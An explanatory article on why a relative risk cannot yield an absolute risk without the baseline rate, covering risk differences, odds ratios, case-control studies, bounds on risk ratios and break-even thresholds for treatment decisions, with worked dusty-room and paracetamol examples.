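# Why a relative risk cannot give an absolute risk without the baseline rate

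## What absolute, relative and baseline risk mean

In medicine and epidemiology, relative risk compares how likely an outcome is in two groups of people. Newspapers, drug leaflets and trial reports usually give it as a percentage, as in "working in a dusty room raises the risk of lung scarring by 50%". That sentence compares the risk in dusty rooms with the risk in clean ones, but readers can't tell from it how many people in either kind of room get scarred lungs. If 2 in every 1,000 clean-room workers develop scarring in a year, a 50% increase means that 3 in 1,000 dusty-room workers do. If the clean-room figure is 200 in 1,000, the dusty-room figure is 300 in 1,000. In *The Language of Comparisons*, a paper on teaching people to write with numbers, Polito calls this a "missing comparison", where the writer leaves out a key number. Here that number is the baseline risk, which readers cannot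 work out from the 50%.

### The measures and their formulas

An absolute risk is the probability that an outcome happens to a stated group in a stated period. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for systematic reviews of medical evidence, gives the example that at a risk of 0.1, about 10 people in every 100 will have the outcome. The baseline risk is the absolute risk without the exposure or treatment in question. In a trial, it is the risk in the comparison group, and some authors call it the "control event rate" or "comparator group risk". In the formulas below, $p_0$ is the baseline risk and $p_1$ is the risk with the exposure or treatment.

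One invented example can carry all the definitions. A firm has 1,000 workers in clean rooms and 1,000 in dusty rooms, alike in every other way. Over one year, 2 of the clean-room workers and 3 of the dusty-room workers develop scarring of the lungs. Over the same year, 200 of the clean-room workers and 300 of the dusty-room workers have a cough that lasts a month. (A real study could conclude nothing from 2 cases against 3. The example ignores chance.)

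The relative risk, or multiplier, is the risk with the exposure divided by the baseline risk:

$$RR = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The relative risk, also called the risk ratio, is 0.003 / 0.002 = 1.5 for scarring and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for the cough. A value of 1 means that the two risks are equal. The relative risk cannot be calculated when the baseline risk is zero, as in a study with no events in its comparison group. Higgins and colleagues note that statisticians usually avoid this problem by adding half an event to each count in the table.

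The relative risk increase is the change in risk as a percentage of the baseline, and the relative risk reduction is its counterpart for a fall:

$$RRI = (RR - 1) \times 100\% \qquad RRR = (1 - RR) \times 100\%$$

A relative risk of 1.5 is a 50% increase in risk, one of 3 is a 200% increase, and one of 0.25 is a 75% reduction.

The risk difference replaces the division with a subtraction:

$$RD = p_1 - p_0 = p_0 \times (RR - 1)$$

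Dust adds 1 case of scarring per 1,000 workers, or 0.1 percentage points, and 100 cases of the cough per 1,000, or 10 percentage points. In both cases the risk difference is half the baseline, as the second form of the formula shows. A risk difference should also be read alongside its baseline. Higgins and colleagues point out that a difference of 2 percentage points can be a trivial change from 58% to 60% or a tripling from 1% to 3%.

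The number needed to treat is how many people must have a treatment, on average, to prevent one outcome. Cook and Sackett (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, credit it to Laupacis and colleagues, and its formula is one division:

$$NNT = \frac{1}{|RD|}$$

Suppose that face masks bring the dusty-room risks back down to the clean-room level. The baseline is then the risk in a dusty room without a mask, which is 3 in 1,000 for scarring and 300 in 1,000 for the cough. The relative risk is 2/3, a reduction of 33%. This 33% fall reverses the 50% rise caused by the dust because it is a percentage of the higher, dusty-room risk. The firm must put masks on 1,000 workers for a year to prevent one case of scarring, but on only 10 to prevent one cough. Each of these numbers is 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction. For a harmful exposure, 1 divided by the absolute risk increase gives the number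 needed to harm, so there is one extra case of scarring for every 1,000 workers the firm moves into the dust for a year.

Cook and Sackett offer a shortcut for a person whose baseline risk differs from that of the people in a study. If the person's baseline is *f* times the study's and the relative risk stays the same, the number needed to treat is the study's figure divided by *f*. Among workers with half the study's baseline risk of scarring, 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000 people must wear masks to prevent one case. The shortcut depends on the relative risk staying the same, which it does not always do.

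| Measure | Formula | Lung scarring | Month-long cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk (clean room) | $p_0$ | 2 in 1,000 (0.2%) | 200 in 1,000 (20%) |
| Risk with dust | $p_1$ | 3 in 1,000 (0.3%) | 300 in 1,000 (30%) |
| Relative risk | $p_1 / p_0$ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Relative risk increase | $(RR - 1) \times 100\%$ | 50% | 50% |
| Risk difference | $p_1 - p_0$ | 0.1 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
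| Number needed to harm (dust), or to treat (masks) | $1 / \lvert RD \rvert$ | 1,000 | 10 |

A reader who saw only the two relative rows could not tell the scarring from the cough. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current reporting standard for randomised trials, which recommends reporting both an absolute and a relative measure for any yes-or-no outcome. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites earlier reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trial reports gave both, and the absolute measure was missing much more often than the relative one.

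### Percent, percentage points and "times"

A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. *Percentages and percentage points*, a guidance page from Britain's Office for National Statistics, gives the example that 10% falling by 1 percentage point becomes 9%, while 10% falling by 1% becomes 9.9%. In the dusty rooms, the risk of the cough rises from 20% to 30%, which is a rise of 50% or 10 percentage points. A reader who mistakes the 50% for percentage points will think the risk rose from 20% to 70%. For scarring, the same mistake gives a risk of 50.2%, about 170 times the true figure of 0.3%.

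Careful writers produce ambiguous phrases too. A Cochrane summary on how to present health statistics describes one osteoporosis drug in several ways, including that it "cuts the risk of fracture by 50%" and that with it "five per cent less would suffer a fracture". These two descriptions agree only if the baseline risk is 10% and "five per cent" means 5 percentage points, so that the risk falls to 5%. A reader who took "five per cent less" as a relative reduction would calculate a risk of 9.5%.

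Small differences in wording can change the size of the effect described. A risk that is "50% higher" is 1.5 times the original, while one that is "50% as high" is 0.5 times the original. If the original risk is 2 in 1,000, the first is 3 in 1,000 and the second is 1 in 1,000. Similarly, reducing a risk by 25% leaves three quarters of it, while reducing it to 25% of what it was leaves one quarter.

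"Times more" is worse, because readers disagree about its meaning. Columbia Journalism Review reports that some people take "three times more than" a 3% fee to mean 12%, the original 3% plus three times 3%. It recommends "three times as much as", which everyone takes to mean 9%. Higgins and colleagues themselves write "three times more likely" for a risk ratio of 3, and correctly give the increase as 200% in the next sentence. The two readings differ greatly for small multipliers: "1.5 times more likely" could mean 3 in 1,000 or 5 in 1,000 from a baseline of 2. Writers also confuse percentages with multipliers. Language Log's *Twice, or a hundred times, whatever …* criticizes a newspaper story about alcohol-related disease in Scotland in which "99% more likely", a near doubling, became a risk "almost 100 times" as great.

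### Why a risk needs a group, an outcome and a period

"The risk of lung scarring is 0.2%" is incomplete because it doesn't name the group it applies to. It may be true of clean-room workers and false of miners, or true of the whole workforce and false of its smokers. *A review of risk concepts and models*, which deals with stroke, points out that whoever runs a study defines the group, which can be every patient or only patients of a certain age and sex. Each choice produces a different absolute risk, and all of them can be correct.

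A change in the outcome being measured is harder to notice. *Understanding and Communicating Risk* (Zavala and Stout, 2022), a letter that urges doctors to report absolute and relative risk together, works through an example about "adverse outcomes" of COVID-19 in older people. When it gives the risk difference, it describes the extra cases as "deaths". The arithmetic is the same either way, but the meaning changes because an adverse outcome may be a hospital stay.

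An absolute risk depends on the period it covers. *What is the point*, an article on breast screening, uses an average driver's chance of dying in a car accident over one year as an example of an absolute risk. Over ten years that chance would be nearly ten times as large. In the dusty-room example, suppose that the yearly risks stay constant for workers not yet affected. The ten-year risk of scarring is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 20 in 1,000, in clean rooms and about 30 in 1,000 in dusty ones, and the relative risk barely changes, from 1.5 to 1.49. When an outcome is common, as the cough is, the relative risk also depends on the period. Over ten years 89% of clean-room workers and 97% of dusty-room workers have the cough at least once, so the relative risk falls from 1.5 to 1.09, though the dust is just as harmful as before.

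The number needed to treat also depends on the time period. The firm would need to put 1,000 workers in masks for one year to prevent one case of scarring, but only about 100 if they wore them for ten years. *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, an article about heart and kidney trials, therefore asks journals to require the time horizon along with the baseline event rate.

### Survival ratio, odds and odds ratio

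Every outcome has a mirror image: some workers get the cough, and the rest do not. The survival ratio compares the chances of escaping.

$$SR = \frac{1 - p_1}{1 - p_0}$$

The name "survival ratio" fits best when the outcome is death, but the formula works for any outcome. For the cough it is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, and for scarring it is 0.997 / 0.998, or about 0.999. So "50% more workers had the cough" and "12.5% fewer workers stayed free of it" describe the same facts. For scarring, 50% more workers had it and about 0.1% fewer stayed free of it. Switching from counting the sick to counting the healthy changes only the sign of a risk difference, but it gives a quite different relative risk. Huitfeldt's *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) traces the argument over which ratio to prefer to a 1958 paper by Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, who held that the answer depends on whether the exposure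 harms or protects.

Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event, $p / (1 - p)$. A risk of 0.5 is odds of 1, and a risk of 0.95 is odds of 19. The odds ratio compares two odds:

$$OR = \frac{p_1 / (1 - p_1)}{p_0 / (1 - p_0)} = \frac{RR}{SR}$$

Researchers use odds ratios, which are less intuitive than relative risks, partly because some studies allow no other measure. In a case-control study, they recruit people with a disease and people without it, then compare the two groups' past exposures. The researchers choose what share of participants have the disease, so they can't use that share to estimate anyone's risk, but they can still calculate an odds ratio.

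Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, use the right-hand form, the relative risk divided by the survival ratio, to explain when an odds ratio can be used in place of a relative risk. When an outcome is rare in both groups, nearly everyone avoids it, so the survival ratio is close to 1 and dividing by it changes the relative risk little. The table keeps the relative risk at 1.5 and raises the baseline risk.

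| Baseline risk | Risk with exposure | Relative risk | Survival ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5 | 0.999 | 1.502 |
| 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 0.944 | 1.59 |
| 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.875 | 1.71 |
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6 |

Zavala and Stout hold the odds ratio fixed and vary the baseline. They take a published odds ratio of 2.65 for adverse outcomes of COVID-19 in people over 75. If the baseline risk among younger people is 0.1%, the relative risk is also 2.65. If the baseline is 30%, the older group's risk is 53.2% and the relative risk is only 1.77. Their rule of thumb is that the odds ratio and relative risk are close when the outcome has a frequency below 10%. If "frequency" refers to the baseline alone, the rule works for modest effects but is unreliable for large ones. For example, a baseline of 9% with an odds ratio of 10 gives a risk of about 50% with the exposure,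 and a relative risk of 5.5.

Mistaking an odds ratio for a relative risk always exaggerates the effect, whether it is an increase or a decrease. The odds ratio for masks against the cough is 0.58. Read as a relative risk, it would mean a 42% reduction, but the actual reduction is 33%. In a trial of subsidies for malaria tests, which *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* reanalyses, 73.8% of feverish people with the subsidy had a test, compared with 51% of those without it. The relative risk is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7. The error is common in published research. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a 2001 review in which 26% of studies in obstetrics and gynaecology misread odds ratios as relative risks, and a 2012 review that found the same error in 23.2% of studies in obesity research.

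A reader who knows the baseline can convert one into the other:

$$RR = \frac{OR}{1 - p_0 + p_0 \times OR}$$

With an odds ratio of 2.65 and a baseline risk of 0.3, the relative risk is 2.65 / (0.7 + 0.795) = 1.77, the figure Zavala and Stout reach. Both terms in the denominator depend on the baseline, so for a common outcome a reader who has only the odds ratio cannot calculate even the relative risk.

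## Why a ratio alone leaves the absolute risk undetermined

Even a reader who has the relative risk itself cannot work out from it how likely the outcome is. The definition of relative risk rearranges to

$$p_1 = RR \times p_0$$

Once the relative risk is filled in, the equation still has two unknowns, the risks in the two groups. With a relative risk of 1.5, the scarring and the cough both satisfy it. George and colleagues give the example of a ratio of 2, which fits risks of 0.1% and 0.2% as well as 45% and 90%.

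Multiplying two risks by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. If both risks are below 1%, for example, multiplying them by 100 makes the baseline risk and the risk difference 100 times as large and the number needed to treat a hundredth of what it was. Two situations can therefore have the same relative risk but differ in all three quantities, so no formula can calculate any of them from the relative risk alone. A more precise relative risk doesn't help, because a value of exactly 1.500 is as compatible with a baseline of 0.2% or 60% as "about 1.5" is.

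On a graph of the risk with exposure against the baseline risk, each relative risk is a straight line through the origin, and every point on the line is a possible pair of risks. The risk difference is the vertical gap between that line and the line for a relative risk of 1, where the two risks are equal. The gap is almost zero near the origin and widens steadily as the baseline risk rises.

### What the ratio rules out

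The lines on that graph stop at the edge, because no probability can be greater than 1. This is the one piece of information about absolute risk that a ratio does carry. If $p_1$ is at most 1, then $RR \times p_0$ is at most 1, and so

$$p_0 \le \frac{1}{RR} \qquad \text{when } RR > 1$$

A relative risk of 2 is impossible if the baseline is above 50%, because doubling the baseline would give a risk above 100%. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* (Chao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the largest possible relative risk as 10 at a baseline of 10%, 2 at 50% and 1.25 at 80%.

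The cap on the baseline also caps the risk difference. The risk difference is $p_0 \times (RR - 1)$, which is largest when $p_0$ is as large as it can be, at $1/RR$:

$$0 < RD \le 1 - \frac{1}{RR} \qquad \text{when } RR > 1$$

For a relative risk of 2, the right-hand side is 0.5. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care*, a philosophy paper on which measures doctors and health officials need, gives the same range for this ratio, from infinitesimally small up to 0.5.

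When the relative risk $RR$ is below 1, the baseline risk can be anything up to 100%. The risk with the treatment cannot exceed $RR$, and the fall in risk cannot exceed $1 - RR$. A treatment that cuts a risk by 25% therefore cannot lower it by more than 25 percentage points, and it lowers it by that much only when the baseline is 100%.

| Relative risk | Usual wording | Highest possible baseline | Highest possible risk with exposure | Largest possible change |
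|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900% higher | 10% | 100% | up 90 points |
| 2 | 100% higher | 50% | 100% | up 50 points |
| 1.5 | 50% higher | 66.7% | 100% | up 33.3 points |
| 1.1 | 10% higher | 90.9% | 100% | up 9.1 points |
| 0.9 | 10% lower | 100% | 90% | down 10 points |
| 0.5 | 50% lower | 100% | 50% | down 50 points |
| 0.1 | 90% lower | 100% | 10% | down 90 points |

In every row the smallest possible change is just above zero. The bounds are most useful for modest ratios. For example, a 10% higher risk can add at most 9.1 cases per 100 people, whatever the outcome. Only a relative risk of exactly 1 determines the risk difference, which is then zero, but the risk itself could still be anything.

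Researchers can overlook the limit that the baseline puts on a relative risk. In one of the invented studies that Chao and colleagues use, all 60 exposed people fall ill, against 5 of the 60 unexposed. The relative risk is 12, the highest possible with a baseline of 5 in 60. But the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.18 to 27.77, the range of values plausible given the data. A relative risk of 27.77 would need a baseline of 3.6% or less, so anyone who quotes the top of that interval is also making a claim about the baseline, perhaps without noticing.

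### The same gap in a medicine dose

Likewise, "twice the usual dose" of a medicine doesn't give a number of milligrams unless the usual dose is known. For paracetamol (acetaminophen), the usual dose varies widely from person to person. The UK National Health Service (NHS) page *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* lists a dose of 60 mg for a baby of 3 to 5 months and 500 mg for a child of 10 or 11. The NHS page *Paracetamol for adults* lists a dose of one or two 500 mg tablets. Doubling the usual dose gives 120 mg for the baby, 1,000 mg for the child, and either 1,000 mg or 2,000 mg for an adult, depending on whether they usually take one tablet or two. For an adult, 1,000 mg is within the limit for a single dose, while 2,000 mg is double that limit.

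Comparing the strengths of two bottles likewise doesn't give the strength of either. The adult liquid contains 250 mg or 500 mg in every 5 ml, and the children's liquid contains 120 mg or 250 mg. Suppose the labels have come off a pair of bottles, either both adult or both children's, and the only surviving note is that one is about half as strong as the other. The note identifies the weaker bottle, but it is true of both pairs, so 10 ml from that bottle could contain 240 mg or 500 mg. Nobody could tell from the note whether that was a safe amount for a four-year-old.

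The analogy with doses is inexact. A relative risk of 2 means the baseline risk is at most 50%, because no risk can exceed 100%, while "twice the dose" sets no upper limit on the original dose, because any number of milligrams can be doubled.

Harm is also not proportional to dose. The *Summary of Product Characteristics* for 1,000 mg paracetamol tablets, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), gives a maximum daily dose of 4 g. It lists liver damage as possible in adults who have taken 10 g or more, or 5 g or more if they have risk factors such as regular heavy drinking. *Role of Mitochondrial Iron Uptake in Acetaminophen Hepatotoxicity* explains why. At normal doses, the body attaches 85–90% of the drug to harmless carrier molecules and passes it out in the urine. Enzymes turn a small part of the rest into a toxic product, which glutathione neutralises. In an overdose, the safe routes reach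 their limit, more of the toxic product forms, and the glutathione runs out. Going from 500 mg to 1,000 mg therefore does not double the harm to the liver, and going from 5 g to 10 g may far more than double it.

Doubling a risk always doubles the expected number of cases, so a reader who knows the relative risk and the baseline rate can multiply them to get the absolute risk. Working out the harm from a dose in milligrams also requires knowing how harm rises with dose.

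### Facts that supply the missing number

One more fact about the same people over the same period is usually enough to determine both risks, because it gives a second equation. Each row of the table starts from a relative risk of 2 and gives the same result, a baseline risk of 0.8% and a risk of 1.6% with the exposure.

| Extra fact | Calculation | With a relative risk of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | $p_1 = RR \times p_0$ | 2 × 0.8% = 1.6% |
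| Risk with the exposure | $p_0 = p_1 / RR$ | 1.6% / 2 = 0.8% |
| Risk difference | $p_0 = RD / (RR - 1)$ | 0.8 points / 1 = 0.8% |
| Overall rate and share exposed | $p_0 = \dfrac{\text{overall rate}}{1 + \text{share} \times (RR - 1)}$ | 1% / 1.25 = 0.8% |

A relative risk and a risk difference together determine the absolute risks, unless the relative risk is 1, in which case both mean only that there is no effect. The number needed to treat can replace the risk difference, because 1 divided by it is the size of the risk difference.

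Readers most often need the last row, because official statistics tend to cover whole populations, which include both exposed and unexposed people. Suppose a quarter of 10,000 people are exposed, the overall rate is 1%, and the relative risk is 2. There are 100 cases. Each of the 2,500 exposed people has twice the baseline risk, so as a group they are equivalent to 5,000 people at baseline risk. Adding the 7,500 unexposed people gives 12,500, and dividing 100 cases by 12,500 gives a baseline risk of 0.8%. As a check, 0.8% of 7,500 is 60 cases and 1.6% of 2,500 is 40 cases, which add up to 100. The general formula comes from an equation that Chao and colleagues use in their simulations, in which the overall rate is the average of the two groups' risks, weighted by group size.

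Doubling the overall rate here would give 2% instead of 1.6%, because the overall rate already includes the extra cases among the exposed. The error is small when few people are exposed. For example, StatPearls, an online medical reference, uses the general population's yearly seizure risk of 0.057% as the baseline for a drug that raises the risk to 0.16%, a relative risk of 2.8. If 1% of the population took the drug, the true baseline would be less than 2% lower than the figure used.

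Even if the share of people exposed is unknown, the overall rate considerably narrows the range of possible absolute risks. If nobody is exposed, the baseline equals the overall rate, and if everybody is exposed, it equals the overall rate divided by the relative risk. With an overall rate of 1% and a relative risk of 2, the baseline must lie between 0.5% and 1%, and the risk with the exposure between 1% and 2%.

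*Breast cancer risk prediction and individualised screening based on common genetic variation* describes a method by Gail and colleagues that estimates a woman's personal risk by combining relative risks from case-control studies with breast cancer rates from a national registry. To get the baseline rate at each age, the method multiplies the registry's rate by 1 minus the population attributable risk, the share of all cases that would disappear if everyone had the baseline risk. In the example of 10,000 people, the 40 exposed cases would fall to 20, so 20 of the 100 cases would disappear. The attributable risk is therefore 20%, and the baseline risk is 1% × 0.8 = 0.8%, as before. The method also allows for the chance that a woman dies of something else first.

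A second ratio can sometimes stand in for an absolute number. The survival ratio, which compares the chances of escaping the outcome, does change when both risks are multiplied by 100, so the two ratios together fix the baseline:

$$p_0 = \frac{1 - SR}{RR - SR}$$

For the cough in the dusty rooms, the relative risk of 1.5 and the survival ratio of 0.875 give a baseline of 0.125 / 0.625 = 20%, which is correct. Since the odds ratio is the relative risk divided by the survival ratio, readers can also calculate the baseline from a report that gives both the relative risk and the odds ratio. When the outcome is rare, however, rounding makes the result too imprecise to be useful. The scarring has a relative risk of 1.5 and an odds ratio that a journal would print as 1.50. Those two figures fit any baseline from almost zero to about 0.7%, and the true baseline is 0.2%.

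All these calculations assume that the ratio and the extra fact describe the same group. Combining a ratio from one country with a baseline from another gives a reasonable estimate of absolute risk only if the relative risk is about the same in both countries.

### Why case-control studies yield a ratio but no risk

Some studies cannot be used to find the baseline rate. One of the best-known examples is Doll and Hill's *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). Interviewers in London hospitals asked 709 patients with lung cancer about their smoking. For each of them, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Among the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked as much as one cigarette a day for a year, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group.

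The percentage of smokers or non-smokers in the study who had lung cancer is not their risk of the disease. Of the 1,269 male smokers, 647 (51%) had lung cancer, as did 2 of the 29 male non-smokers (7%). These percentages depend on how many comparison patients Doll and Hill recruited. They recruited one for each cancer patient, so half the men in the study had the disease. If they had recruited ten for each, the 51% would have been about 9%.

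Rosendaal and Reitsma illustrate this with an invented population of 10,000 people whose risks are known. Of these, 8,000 lack a certain trait and have a 1% risk of disease, and 2,000 have the trait and a 2.5% risk. That makes 80 cases without the trait and 50 with it. A case-control study would include all 130 cases but only a fraction of the healthy people. The table also shows the "risks" a careless reader would calculate from each sample.

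| Healthy people included | Apparent risk without the trait | Apparent risk with the trait | Apparent relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 2.54 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 2.22 | 2.54 |
| 1 in 100 | 50.3% | 71.9% | 1.43 | 2.54 |

In a case-control study, the apparent risks and the apparent relative risk both depend on how many healthy people the researchers chose to include. The odds ratio stays the same, because including only 1 healthy person in 10 makes the odds of disease ten times as large in both groups, and the tens cancel. Because of this cancellation, the odds ratio can't show how common the disease is. For rare diseases the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so a case-control study can estimate the relative risk well without providing a baseline rate to apply it to.

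The statistician Jerome Cornfield, in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, wrote out what is missing. Let $P$ be the proportion of the whole population with the disease, $a$ the proportion of sick people who smoke and $b$ the proportion of healthy people who smoke. The risk for a smoker is then

$$\frac{aP}{aP + b(1 - P)}$$

A case-control study measures $a$, the proportion of cases who smoke, and $b$, the proportion of controls who smoke, but it cannot measure $P$, the proportion of the population with the disease. When $P$ is small, the smoker's risk is close to $P \times a/b$, and the non-smoker's is close to $P \times (1-a)/(1-b)$. Dividing one by the other cancels $P$, so the ratio can be estimated from $a$ and $b$ as long as $P$ is known to be small. Each risk on its own is proportional to $P$, so estimating it requires the value of $P$.

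Doll and Hill's own introduction contains figures that can fill the gap. They cite a death rate from lung cancer among men of 10.6 per 100,000 in 1936–39, and of 1.1 per 100,000 in 1901–20. Their interviews combined with the later rate give a yearly risk of about 11 per 100,000 for smokers and 0.8 for non-smokers. With the earlier rate, the risks are about 1.1 and 0.08. The odds ratio is 14 both times. (This is only an illustration, since the rates cover men of all ages in earlier decades, and the 14 rests on just two non-smokers with cancer.)

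George and colleagues write that case-control studies cannot report a relative risk at all. Miettinen (1976), in *Estimability and estimation in case-referent studies*, considered such statements too strong. If researchers add the overall rate of the disease at each age, they can estimate the risk for exposed and unexposed people separately, without assuming that the disease is rare. Designs in which researchers pick the healthy comparison people from those still at risk when each case occurs also give an exact ratio of disease rates, even for common diseases. In both cases, researchers still need a number from outside the study to get an absolute risk.

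What can researchers conclude if they have no outside number? King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, build on work by the economist Charles Manski to answer this. The risk itself could be anything between 0 and 1, the relative risk lies between 1 and the odds ratio, and the risk difference lies between 0 and

$$\frac{\sqrt{OR} - 1}{\sqrt{OR} + 1}$$

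An odds ratio of 2 allows a risk difference of at most 17 points, much less than the 50 points that a relative risk of 2 allows. King and Zeng apply the bounds to an invented study of heart disease in which 60% of the patients and 49% of the healthy people smoke. If the rate of heart disease in the population is unknown, the relative risk is somewhere between 1 and about 1.6, and smoking adds between 0 and 11 percentage points to the risk. If researchers know only that between 5% and 15% of the population has heart disease, even this rough range narrows the relative risk to between 1.46 and 1.53, the smokers' risk to between 6% and 18%, and the risk difference to between 2.1 and 5.6 points.

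### The objection that most outcomes are rare

Someone could object that the missing baseline matters less than this suggests. Most diseases and accidents are rare, so a reader who hears that a risk has doubled can assume that it was small and is still small, and will usually be right.

Assuming that an outcome is rare narrows the range of possible absolute increases. If "rare" means a baseline below 1%, a relative risk of 2 adds less than 1 percentage point, whereas the ratio alone would allow an increase of up to 50 points. But the narrower range comes entirely from the 1%, a rough baseline that the reader has implicitly supplied from general knowledge. That knowledge may be sound for a familiar disease, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar one, and it can be wrong for a particular group or period, as it would be for the month-long cough among the clean-room workers.

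Baseline rates vary widely even among rare outcomes. The seizure drug in the StatPearls example has a relative risk of 2.8 and adds about 1,030 seizures per million people in a year. Zavala and Stout, in *Understanding and Communicating Risk*, calculate a relative risk of 5.2 for a rare kind of blood clot in the brain after one COVID-19 vaccine, from about 5 cases per million people a year to 26. Even if the higher rate lasted a full year instead of the three weeks they assume, the vaccine would add 21 cases per million. That is about one-fiftieth as many as the drug adds, although the vaccine's relative risk is higher.

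Instead of just calling a disease rare, a reader might consider baseline rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely. Their average is 0.37%, so a doubling of risk would add 0.37 percentage points on average. The calculation is legitimate, but nearly all of the result comes from the highest guess. If that guess were 5% instead of 1%, the average increase would be 1.7 points. More data would gradually correct a bad guess about most uncertain quantities, but King and Zeng point out that case-control data cannot correct this one, however large the study, because they contain no information about how common the disease is.

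## Choosing between two options when only the multiplier is known

Someone who cannot work out how likely an outcome is may still be able to choose between two ways of preventing it. Suppose the firm with the dusty rooms can buy either of two masks, which cost the same and are equally comfortable. Mask A cuts the risk of lung scarring by a third and mask B cuts it by half, in each case compared with wearing no mask. The firm has no idea how common scarring is, but it should still buy mask B. The difference between the two risks is

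$$p_0 \times RR_A - p_0 \times RR_B = p_0 \times (RR_A - RR_B)$$

The bracket is 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6. Because this is positive, mask B leaves fewer workers with scarring than mask A at any baseline risk above zero, but the firm cannot tell how many fewer without knowing the baseline. At the dusty-room risk of 3 in 1,000, mask B prevents 0.5 more cases per 1,000 workers each year than mask A. If the same percentages applied to the month-long cough, with its risk of 300 in 1,000, mask B would prevent 50 more cases per 1,000.

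This comparison works only if both reductions are measured against the same baseline. If the maker of mask A had measured its one-third reduction against workers who wore mask B, mask A would be better, because it would leave a third of the original risk and mask B would leave half.

The masks must also impose the same burden, which includes side effects and inconvenience as well as price. Jäntgen proves the result for equal burdens in *How to measure effect sizes for rational decision-making*, but sets it aside because treatments rarely if ever impose the same burden. The multiplier also settles the choice when the safer option is less burdensome, but generally not when it is more burdensome.

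### When the better option costs more

Sprenger and Stegenga (2017), in *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, model this choice with expected utility, which is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. A patient can take treatment A or a cheaper alternative B, which may be another drug, a placebo or nothing. The outcome is recovery, so the "risk" in this model is the chance of something good. Let $p_1$ be the chance of recovery with A and $p_0$ the chance with B. Recovery is worth $u$ to the patient, staying ill is worth $u'$, and the treatments cost $a$ and $b$. Then

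$$EU(A) = p_1 u + (1 - p_1)u' - a \qquad EU(B) = p_0 u + (1 - p_0)u' - b$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$EU(A) - EU(B) = (p_1 - p_0)(u - u') - (a - b)$$

The patient does better with A when this is above zero, which happens when

$$RD > k \qquad \text{where } k = \frac{a - b}{u - u'}$$

The number $k$ is the extra burden of A as a fraction of the value of recovering. A patient with a $k$ of 0.1 would accept that burden if A raised the chance of recovery by more than 10 percentage points, and would refuse it for a smaller gain. Anyone who knows $k$ and the risk difference can therefore choose. The number needed to treat works equally well, since it is 1 divided by the risk difference.

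Knowing $k$ and the relative risk is not enough. The risk difference equals $p_0 \times (RR - 1)$, so the condition for choosing A becomes

$$p_0 \times (RR - 1) > k$$

and the baseline is still in it. Jäntgen gives an example with a relative risk of 1.25 and a $k$ of 0.1. The table puts it in units, with recovery worth 100 to the patient and A costing 10 more than B.

| Chance of recovery with B | Chance with A | Gain in points | Value of the gain minus the extra cost |
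|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| 30% | 37.5% | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 12.5 | +2.5 |
| 80% | 100% | 20 | +10 |

At a baseline of 30% the patient should refuse A, and at 50% the patient should take it, although the relative risk, the costs and the value of recovery are the same in both rows. The choice flips at 40%, the break-even baseline, where the benefit exactly equals the cost. In general,

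$$p^* = \frac{k}{|RR - 1|}$$

which here is 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4. A patient does not need to know the baseline precisely. It is enough to know which side of 40% it falls on.

Sprenger and Stegenga make a small error in their proof when they write that a given relative risk leaves the baseline free to take any value between 0 and 1. A relative risk of 1.25 rules out any baseline above 80%. The gain from A can therefore never exceed 20 points, and a patient whose $k$ is above 0.2 can refuse A without knowing the baseline. For example, if A's extra cost were 25% of the value of recovery, the break-even baseline would be 100%, which is impossible with this relative risk. Their conclusion that the relative risk is not always sufficient still holds, but a modest relative risk can be enough to reject a treatment whose extra cost is high relative to the value of recovery.

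### The break-even baseline for harms

Most published percentages concern harms, such as deaths or fractures. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care*, a 2025 preprint by the philosopher Veli-Pekka Parkkinen, notes that the same model covers harms if the chooser replaces the chance of the harm with the chance of avoiding it. This changes the ratio. When recovery rises from 40% to 50%, the relative increase is 25%, but the share of patients who stay ill falls from 60% to 50%, a relative reduction of 17%. So the relative risk in the break-even formula must refer to the same outcome as the baseline.

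For an option that reduces a harm, $k$ is the option's extra cost as a fraction of how bad the harm is, and the option is worth choosing when the baseline is above

$$p^* = \frac{k}{1 - RR}$$

In *When should an effective treatment be used?*, Sinclair, Cook and colleagues define the threshold number needed to treat as the number of patients at which the harm of treating them all equals the benefit of preventing one event. The minimum event rate that justifies treatment is then 1 divided by the product of this threshold and the relative risk reduction. This is the break-even baseline again, because the threshold is $1/k$.

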